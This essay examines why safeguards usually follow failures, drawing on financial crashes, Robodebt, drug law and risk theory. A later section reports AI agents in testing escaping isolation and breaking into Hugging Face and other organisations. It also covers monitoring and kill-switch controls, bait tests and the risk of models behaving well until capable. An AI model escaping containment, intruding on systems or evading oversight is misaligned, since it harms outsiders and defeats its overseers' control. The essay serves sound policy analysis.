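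Kingdon's theory can explain almost any outcome afterwards, but it is little help in predicting which events will open a window. The political scientist Thomas Birkland was more specific in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or threatening, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that such an event changes policy mainly when an organised group is ready to use it. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for measures to prevent earthquake damage, but there was much less of a community doing the same for hurricanes.

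Birkland's definition helps explain the difference between markets and public administration. Everyone could see the flash crash and England's exam grades at once, and the response took weeks for the crash and days for the grades. Horizon's shortfalls and Robodebt's letters reached people one at a time, so although they did far more harm than the exam grades, the harm did not become obvious on any single day.

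Media attention seems to be part of why safeguards so often follow failures. Another of Romano's papers, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, found more media coverage of banking and more activity in Congress before crisis laws than before other banking laws.

Attention is not always enough, though, as the study of natural disasters suggests. A scandal changes few minds when opinions are already fixed, according to Prospect magazine's review of a book on corporate scandals by Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee. In 2023 Culpepper and Lee surveyed 36,000 people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States about climate change. Americans held much the same views as the others but were exceptionally certain that they understood the issue. The review also cites cryptocurrency, where the collapse of the FTX exchange in 2022 could have led to regulation but ran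 into the same polarisation.

### Who pays and who benefits

A safeguard usually costs a few organisations money now and saves many people smaller sums later. Suppose a new check on orders would cost each of ten brokers $10 million and save each of 50 million investors $4. The check would be worthwhile, saving $200 million for $100 million. But each broker has good reason to spend a million dollars on lawyers and lobbyists to stop it, while no investor will spend an afternoon defending $4. The economist Mancur Olson called such investors a "latent group", people who share an interest but individually have too little at stake to organise.

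In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, used this idea to explain why financial reform follows crises. He argued that small, well-funded groups normally dominate the making of financial rules, but a crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise investors, who can then win for a while. He thought the risk of the whole financial system collapsing was the hardest problem, because limiting it may also reduce lending and jobs, so even the investors' usual representatives may side with the industry.

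Banner's explanation is compatible with Coffee's. People have suspected stock traders of manipulation and waste since the 1690s, but as long as prices rise, too many people are making money for restrictions to win support. On this account, a crash removes much of the opposition to restrictions, while the critics' arguments stay the same.

The theory needs adjusting for public administration. Robodebt's victims each had far more than $4 at stake, but they did not know one another and many believed the letters. The government department gained from having no safeguard, and it didn't need to lobby anyone because it was already in charge.

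An elected politician who adopts a safeguard may have left office by the time it prevents a disaster, and nobody can see a disaster that didn't happen. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared votes in more than 3,000 counties in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparation. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but showed no response, on average, to preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in future damage, more than $7 of it within one election cycle.

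Those results may understate voters' interest in prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found more support for preparation than legislators assume. Both findings could be right, because people may favour preparation when somebody raises the subject but not notice on election day which president paid for a flood wall. If so, a politician who advertised the flood wall might win votes.

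### Whether reforms last

Coffee also predicted that once a crisis fades, regulators write a reform's detailed rules more and more hesitantly and enforce them weakly, and the legislature finally cuts them back. He called this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". His main examples were the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the banking crisis. By 2012 the Dodd-Frank rules on executive pay were already much looser. Coffee (2018) wrote that American financial rules had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012. He thought Dodd-Frank's stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe downturn, might have been its most useful part, and Congress had rolled those back too.

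Canadian securities enforcement provides some further evidence. It rose after the 2008 financial crisis and fell in later years, according to researchers writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2018), who used the Ontario regulator to represent the whole country. The fall is ambiguous, because regulators may have finished the cases that the crisis produced.

Romano expects almost the opposite. American laws are hard to pass and therefore hard to repeal, and each one creates groups with an interest in keeping it. Large banks spend heavily to comply with a new rule, then benefit because smaller rivals cannot afford to. She quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, saying that "burdensome regulation acts as a bit of a moat around our business". New rules therefore pile up on top of old ones. Her remedy, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*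 (2013) explains, is to give crisis laws an expiry date so that legislators must review them in calmer times. If Coffee is right, that review would come when the industry was still paying attention but investors no longer were.

The stock-market safeguards mostly followed the pattern Romano would expect. The circuit breakers, the price bands and the market access rule all survived, and the exchanges kept adjusting the first two. The exchanges had already paid for the systems, and a predictable pause protects them too. Australia's general framework for automated decisions looks more like Coffee's curve. Three years after agreeing to consider the framework, the government still has not published a draft. Safeguards may last longer when firms have built them into their equipment than when they depend on a government continuing to restrict itself after the scandal has faded, but a handful of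 cases cannot settle that.

### Designed early, adopted late

Many late safeguards existed as a proposal, a warning or a working example before the failure that led to their adoption.

| Safeguard | What already existed | Failure | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug safety law | A bill before Congress from 1933 | Poisonings of 1937 | 1938 |
| US law on liability for oil spills | Bills from the mid-1970s onwards | *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, 1989 | 1990 |
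| Trading halts across all US markets | Halts and price limits on individual exchanges | Crash of October 1987 | 1988 |
| End of debts based on income averaging alone, Australia | Legal advice from 2014 | Robodebt, from 2015 | 2019 |

The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010, before the flash crash. In the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen wrote a memo recommending compensation for the parents about three years before the government promised it.

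One way to tell what a failure contributed is to compare the safeguard's design before and after it. If the design stayed the same, the failure probably made people willing to adopt the safeguard. Australia is the clearest example, because the 2019 court order rested on much the same objection that government lawyers had raised five years earlier. If the design changed, people learned something from the failure. American drug law is an example of both. Congress had let the bill stall for years, but it added the requirement to show that drugs were safe before sale only after the poisonings.

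Specific safeguards most often had to wait until a failure showed what was needed. The exchanges learned from the morning of 24 August 2015 that stocks could reopen at bad prices after a pause, and they rewrote that part of the rule. Nobody had ignored an existing fix. The delay in adopting general limits is much harder to excuse. Chicago was already using daily price limits before 1987, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns in one of its trading groups before the fault in its router.

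Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Many safeguards are proposed at any time, and after a failure people remember the one that would have helped, but officials had no easy way to pick it out beforehand. Some of the other ideas, such as the ban on index arbitrage that many brokers wanted after the 1987 crash, might have done harm. The biologists' guidelines also turned out to be stricter than necessary, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed them within a few years. An official who turns down an early proposal may be judging an unlikely danger reasonably, and a disaster then provides evidence that the danger was more likely or more harmful than it seemed.

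When a warning concerns a rare event, it is hard to tell whether officials failed to act because they didn't know enough or because they were unwilling. It is easier to tell when the harm has already begun and they have to decide whether to look into it. The best clue is usually how they responded to the warning. The SEC's staff and the exchanges argued in public about the costs of halts and price bands, and gave reasons for rejecting some of them. The Australian department lost cases over averaged income in 2017, didn't appeal, and kept averaging.

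Conti-Brown and his co-authors advise reformers to prepare their ideas before the next shock. This is sound advice for markets, where an unfinished design can delay a safeguard for years, as happened with the price bands. It would have made little difference to Robodebt, where the safeguard needed almost no design, only someone in authority to read the legal advice and stop the scheme.

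## Have safeguards on AI systems followed the same order?

AI companies wrote some of their safeguards before anything had gone wrong, mostly rules about which models are too dangerous to release without extra protection. They added most of their controls on models still in testing after July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out a series of steps by itself. Each step is an automated decision because no person reviews it first. Lawmakers have been slower than the companies. By late November 2026 the US Congress had not voted on a bill to require shutdown controls, and the European Union had postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems.

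### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was meant to have no connection to the internet, but the models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company used only internally. The models seem to have been looking for information about the test.

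Hugging Face found that the agents had reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but saw no sign that they had altered the public models it hosts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also got into other outsiders' systems, including those of a customer of the computing firm Modal Labs.

An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert in June, but the test continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

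| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models in testing reach the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, but the test continues |
| 13 July | Date on the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
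| 7 August | OpenAI says its coming model Astra may pose a critical cyber risk |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces training pauses and new security rules |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra meets its critical threshold |

OpenAI's safeguard lag was days if measured from the breach and about eight weeks if measured from late May. Late May is the fairer starting point for judging the company, because getting out of the test environment was already a failure and led to the break-in. A team at OpenAI saw the fault itself and testing continued, whereas Knight Capital's staff had mostly left their warnings unread.

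The controls that might have prevented the breach already existed. OpenAI's public products run with checks on what a model may do, and the company had reduced them for these tests, presumably because a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about its ability to do so. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, the settings of the ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than 100-fold. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. A company testing its own safeguards after an accident has an interest in a good result, but if the finding is roughly right, OpenAI needed only to keep some checks on during the tests or be much surer of the isolation around them.

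### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let work resume in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps and the rules that followed.

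The new isolation rules are a general limit on what risky programs in the research systems can reach. OpenAI designed them so that a single break-in isn't enough to open a route to the internet.

OpenAI also widened its automated monitoring, which had focused on the training runs and internal uses it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model comparable in scale to the one behind most of the breach. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitor detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

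This is a better default than the one at Knight or Citigroup, where trading continued unless somebody acted on a message. It may still be slow, because the two steps together can take an hour, and Knight lost its $460 million in 45 minutes.

The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the agents. A company that needs 1,000 chips to run its agents would need about 200 more to monitor them. The company therefore has a reason to monitor only some of their work until something goes wrong.

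OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's own posts make that hard to accept in full. In its August post, OpenAI said the first halt came immediately after the breach, and in a later post it said it used the two-week pause to strengthen its training systems. Astra's alarming results also gave it a reason to act. The breach plainly set the timing of the first pauses, however much it influenced the design of the rules.

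OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, and said on 1 September that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic limited its own tests only after they had harmed outsiders. On 30 July the company, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. At the end of August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

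### Why testing counts as use

All of these failures happened during testing. An agent that can reach the internet can damage other people's systems before any customer uses it. The usual advice is to put safeguards in place "before deployment", which normally means before customers get the system. A company could have followed that advice exactly, and its agent could still have broken into Hugging Face.

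The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 aimed their precautions at laboratory work, long before there was a product to sell. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. It said in August that it would revise its safety framework to cover training as well as release.

Public rules are further behind. The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts research, testing and development work on an AI system before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Next Web noted that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. A regulator who learned of such models only at release would date their first use too late, as would anyone who measured safeguard lag from the release date.

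### Thresholds written before the models existed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, is the clearest case of an early safeguard on AI. It sets levels of dangerous ability, and the duties that apply at each, before any model has reached them. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

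On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. The framework then required OpenAI to slow the model's development until the right protections were ready. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, and nobody had reported any harm from the model.

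OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first and planned to widen access later for people who defend systems. It had also trained the model to refuse more. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got through this layer, which is why OpenAI added separate software to detect misuse.

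OpenAI based one test directly on the breach. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the agents had escaped, and planted bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This safeguard measures only that failure. OpenAI cautioned that the figures are for models running without its cyber safeguards, not for normal use.

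The Astra case has two weaknesses as evidence of early safeguards. OpenAI wrote the threshold, measured the model against it and decided when the protections were good enough, which took 25 days. The decision also came less than three weeks after the company had admitted responsibility for the breach, when a careless release would have done it serious harm. The breach can't explain the rule itself, which dates from 2023, but it may explain how strictly OpenAI applied it.

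The delay kept Astra from customers while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. But testers had to run the model inside the company to find out what it could do, so during testing the safety of outsiders depended on how well the model was isolated.

### Commitments loosened before any failure

An early safeguard can be weakened before it is needed. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

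There is a serious argument for dropping a general promise to pause. If one company stops while its rivals continue, the most advanced model may end up with a less careful developer. But such a promise doesn't constrain a company until a model comes close to the limit, and by then the company knows what it would lose by pausing. That August, six months after dropping its general promise, Anthropic did make a narrower pause. With rivals close behind, it paused some of its training after its models had broken into other organisations.

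The European Union's postponement concerned the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI and regulates high-risk systems. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must assess the risks, keep records, and build the system so that a person can override or stop it. High-risk uses include grading students and deciding who is entitled to public benefits. A system like the Dutch tax authority's risk model would probably fall under these duties. Robodebt probably would not, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and dividing a year's pay by 26 is such a rule.

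The EU AI Act's duties for the first group of high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that firms would use to comply were not ready. The SEC postponed part of its market access rule for a similar reason in 2011, and Knight's collapse shows that firms may be unprepared even after a rule is postponed. The European delay is unusual because no scandal under the Act had shown that the duties were needed or that they were badly designed.

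Some AI companies and legislators wrote safeguards while the danger was hypothetical, then weakened them as the cost of complying got closer. This fits fairly well with Coffee's account of financial reform, in which rules weaken once public attention moves on, except that the public had barely begun to pay attention to AI.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), in a libertarian magazine, reported concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The dates do not support that. The draft on Lieu's website carries the date 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face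 Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* pointed out. (Its headline goes slightly too far, because Lieu had drafted the bill by then but not introduced it.)

The sponsors nevertheless used the breach to argue for the bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as an answer to two recent incidents: the breach and the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The second incident may have influenced the draft. The market access rule of 2010 has much the same history. In both cases officials or legislators had a text ready, and a failure gave them an argument for it.

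The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, at companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a company to slow or shut down a system, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

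The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because it counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and the bill requires it to take place "in a controlled environment". A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the agents were inside another company's computers. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the breach was part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Legislators could settle the question by adding a sentence to count any incident that harms an outsider, however the activity began.

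A required off switch might not have helped OpenAI, which could already stop its models and did so once it understood what had happened. In July it took the company nearly a week after the attack to learn that its own agents were responsible, and no order from Washington could have come sooner. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about breaches like this one. The duty to keep a working switch makes more sense for a system that interferes with attempts to shut it down, which the bill also covers, and for a company that is reluctant to use its switch.

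As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it will lapse, and he will have to reintroduce it. It may have a better chance in the new Congress, because Democrats will hold the House majority and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest House post.

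Other bills have different origins. The FRONTIER Act, which would require outside reviews of the most advanced models, was introduced on the same day as Lieu's bill but grew out of a draft from early June. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) reported that the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, cites the breach as an example of the danger. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven AI bills a House committee approved that summer had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding details of the breach, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. The breach has led to letters, hearings and proposals, but no new federal law on AI.

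### Trading agents and the Bank of England

The Bank of England is considering whether markets need a way to halt trading by AI agents, similar to the circuit breakers that American exchanges adopted after the 1987 crash. It is studying this safeguard before the failure it is meant for, since nobody has yet shown that such agents have caused a crash.

The Bank's main worry is herding, in which many agents respond to the same news in the same way. Suppose 50 funds each hold £2 billion of shares and use agents built on the same language model. A bad inflation figure arrives, and each agent sells 5 percent of its fund's shares. Each sale of £100 million looks modest to the fund, but together they come to £5 billion within minutes. Portfolio insurers did something similar in 1987, but they had chosen similar formulas on purpose, while these funds may not know that their agents respond alike.

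Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, explained the research at a conference in Portugal on 30 June (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She said the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulated markets in which AI agents trade. They want to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The work could also examine whether agents can take public policy goals into account, and whether markets need switches that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty models caused a collapse. She also said that having a person approve an agent's every action was unlikely to be realistic.

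That speech followed an argument with Parliament. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall said the job was to monitor whether use was growing as expected and to look for risks nobody had considered. In January 2026 the committee accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*.

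The Bank rejected the charge in a letter that the committee published in April. It said it was running scenarios and simulations, including tests for herding (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit and directed her criticism at the Treasury, which had not yet used its powers to bring large AI and cloud companies under financial supervision.

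By simulating crashes, the Bank of England was doing much more than American regulators did about program trading before 1987, but that research will not protect anyone until it leads to a rule. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described Breeden's speech as a possible shift after years in which officials had said that existing rules were enough. By the end of November the Bank had not proposed a market-wide halt. Its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

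The best argument for patience is how little authority financial firms have given their agents. In October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey answered by 196 firms. Of the 105 that completed the full version, 80 percent already used AI agents, mostly to advise people who then made the decisions, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Only 2 percent of respondents had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10 percent expected agents to do things like execute trades, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The three largest AI model suppliers accounted for 54 percent of the supplier relationships firms reported, so if firms do hand trading to agents, many of those agents will run on the same few models.

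In October, the Financial Conduct Authority went a little further than research by confirming that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. This small safeguard is useful because firms rarely publicise the failures they prevent. If the regulator learns that an AI agent was stopped just before making a bad trade, it can act before a similar trade goes through.

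The survey of firms does not cover households. Small investors can already buy agents that trade for them, and programs that place orders automatically have been on sale to the public for about two decades. Nikhil Rathi, the Financial Conduct Authority's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee that tools offering general information rather than a personal recommendation fall outside its regulation, but he was not yet asking for new powers.

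A broker's checks would stop one customer's agent from trading beyond that customer's limit, but they would not detect 10,000 agents at different brokers each selling £5,000 of the same company's shares for the same reason. Those sales would total £50 million with every order within its limit, and only a control on the stock or the whole market could respond.

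## When can decision authority be handed over before the safeguards are complete?

A firm or government can reasonably hand a decision to a machine before the safeguards are complete if a failure would be small, quickly noticed, easy to trace to the system, reversible and slow to spread. None of the failures described so far had all five features. If a failure could do permanent damage, it is worth installing the safeguard first, even when the failure seems unlikely. Many scholars of risk would accept both statements and disagree mainly about which technologies each one covers.

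### The case for learning from failure

In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A few days later, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), that the accident was no reason to demand proof of safety before trying anything new.

Wildavsky thought that people could not foresee everything a new technology would do, so some faults would appear only in use. Later models are safer than early ones because engineers have corrected those faults. If fear of error prevents the early trials, the faults stay uncorrected. Prevention also uses up money and effort that people will need when something unpredicted goes wrong. He quoted the economist Herbert Simon, who thought that learning from experience was costly, but that trying to predict the lessons of experience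 through research was also costly and often less reliable.

Wildavsky called preventing harm "anticipation" and the ability to recover from it "resilience". He wanted society to use both, guarding against the most likely or most dangerous failures and dealing with the rest as they came. He also wanted variety, so that if one energy source failed, others would still work, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry.

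In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky was more specific about when prevention should come first. According to Short's review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), he preferred it only when people could predict what would go wrong and knew what to do about it. Robodebt meets both conditions, because government lawyers had predicted the legal problem and the remedy was not to average people's incomes. Even on Wildavsky's view, the Australian government should have acted before the scheme began.

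OpenAI applies a similar argument to AI. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected highly capable AI to arrive in a single leap, and so thought the only way to practise was to treat weak models as if they were dangerous. For this reason, it at first held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects progress in smaller steps, so it can learn from each model it releases how to make the next one safe. It calls this "iterative deployment".

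The best evidence for the policy comes from an earlier post. After two years of selling access to its models, OpenAI found that people often misused them in ways other than those it had feared most. Safeguards designed before release would have been aimed partly at the wrong kinds of misuse.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cited Wildavsky's book in arguing against California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed (AEI, 2024). It objected to the belief that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. But it also complained that the bill relied on the vague concept of reasonableness, which suggests that the bill left many details to companies, as the market access rule had.

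### The case against

Some failures could leave nobody to learn from them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He called the reactive approach of waiting, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable" for such risks. His examples included nuclear war, engineered viruses and a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals.

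He gave two further reasons why societies would probably prepare too little. Their habits and institutions developed in response to disasters that most people survived, such as epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. And because everyone benefits when somebody reduces an existential risk, each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a different argument, which also applies to smaller disasters. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will occasionally have an accident however hard people try to prevent it. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in unexpected ways, so several small failures can combine in a way nobody planned for. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next because there is no slack between them.

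Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. Four things went wrong there, and three of them had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together, they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training and made matters worse. Learning from the three earlier failures did not prevent the accident, because none of them had shown what the combination would do. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some systems, shrink them, or redesign them to be simpler and less tightly coupled.

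Perrow's argument also counts against waiting until the safeguards are complete, because safeguards make a system more complex. The fourth failure at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown. The New York Stock Exchange had a milder version of this problem in January 2023, when quotes from its backup system caused the exchange to skip the opening auctions.

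### How the two sides answer each other

Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree less than they first appear to. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accepted that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Bostrom described trial and error as the way people had learned to manage ordinary hazards. They disagree about how many dangers are beyond recovery and whether anyone can identify them in advance.

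Wildavsky replies that the evils that might happen are endless compared with those that have. Guarding against all of them would cost so much that small organisations could not compete. A few large ones would then dominate, and they would all tend to make the same mistake. Bostrom later considered whether the world might need near-total surveillance to stop a few people from using some future technology to destroy civilisation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written in response, argues that a state with such powers would probably do more harm than good.

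Foresight does not guarantee prevention. Bostrom noted that people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway. He also pointed out that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the danger from large ones, so people can sometimes learn about an irreversible disaster from milder versions of it.

OpenAI's policy of gradual release depends on small AI failures being informative about larger ones. Gradual release will help prevent a future model's worst failure if that failure is a larger version of one people have already seen. But if the model behaves well until it is capable enough to do serious harm, earlier releases will make it seem safer than it is. OpenAI partly accepts this objection, since its post describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive.

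Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The post does recommend acting before risks fully materialise, and it lists ways to hold back, such as testing a model in a secure setting or giving it only to trusted users. However, it leaves the company, which earns money from releases, to decide when these apply.

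OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fairly successful trial in which a few staff used a model designed to work alone for long periods and saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. Then it restored limited access. Limiting who can use a model does not by itself limit what the model can reach. The post appeared on 20 July, the day before the company accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach.

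Perrow's critics point to organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, and attribute this to training, learning from experience and a concern for safety at every level. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found that Perrow's fitted better. The nuclear organisations often failed to learn, partly because the lessons threatened their interests.

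Perrow did not think most accidents were inevitable. He classed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as avoidable, because people had made large mistakes. Knight Capital, Robodebt and Horizon also look avoidable. The 1987 stock market crash is a better candidate for a normal accident, because formula selling, index arbitrage and overloaded computers made each other worse, and none of them clearly explains the fall on its own.

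Short objects to Wildavsky on grounds of fairness, because Wildavsky added up the benefits and harms to society and paid little attention to who received which. Trial and error is much easier to defend when the people who choose the trial also suffer from its errors. Knight lost its own money, but with Robodebt the government expected the savings while welfare recipients got the false debts.

### A rule for deciding

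The rule below is an illustration devised here, not a formula from the literature on risk. Suppose that a safeguard costs C, a first failure would cost L, and the chance of that failure over the system's life is p. An owner who installs the safeguard at the start pays C for certain. An owner who waits pays nothing if no failure happens, but otherwise loses L and then pays C as well. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p × (L + C), and installing the safeguard first is cheaper when

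p > C / (L + C)

Knight lost $460 million. If a suitable safeguard had cost $10 million, an invented figure, the threshold would have been 10 divided by 470, or about 2 percent. Knight should then have installed the safeguard first if it thought the chance of such a failure over the whole period of use was higher than that. A risk of half a percent a year adds up to nearly 5 percent over ten years.

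The rule assumes that someone can foresee the failure, that the safeguard works, and that the owner would install it immediately after a failure. The table shows how the threshold moves when circumstances change. The safeguard still costs $10 million in every row.

| Circumstances | Loss the owner counts | Install first if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Knight's actual loss | $460 million | 2% |
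| The safeguard would prevent only half of such failures | $460 million | 4% |
| Staff stop the router after five minutes | $51 million | 16% |
| The owner bears only a tenth of the loss | $46 million | 18% |
| A general limit already caps the loss | $35 million | 22% |
| An irreversible loss | $10 trillion | One in a million |

Slow detection can greatly increase the loss from a failure, because the loss grows until somebody stops the system. Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Robodebt ran for about four years, and its refunds, cancelled debts and compensation came to about A$2.4 billion. With a loss that large, a check costing A$10 million would have been worth paying for if the chance of failure had been above 0.4 percent.

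Owners install too few safeguards partly because they bear only part of the loss. In the shared-loss row, a firm that bears a tenth of the damage will tolerate an 18 percent chance of failure, when society as a whole should tolerate 2 percent. Fines and compensation can close the gap, but only if victims can prove what happened.

Nobody can design a specific safeguard against a failure they can't foresee, so for such failures the rule applies only to general limits. Once a general limit is in place, the owner can wait for evidence before building most of the specific safeguards. This is the best reason to install general limits first, and it fits Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses.

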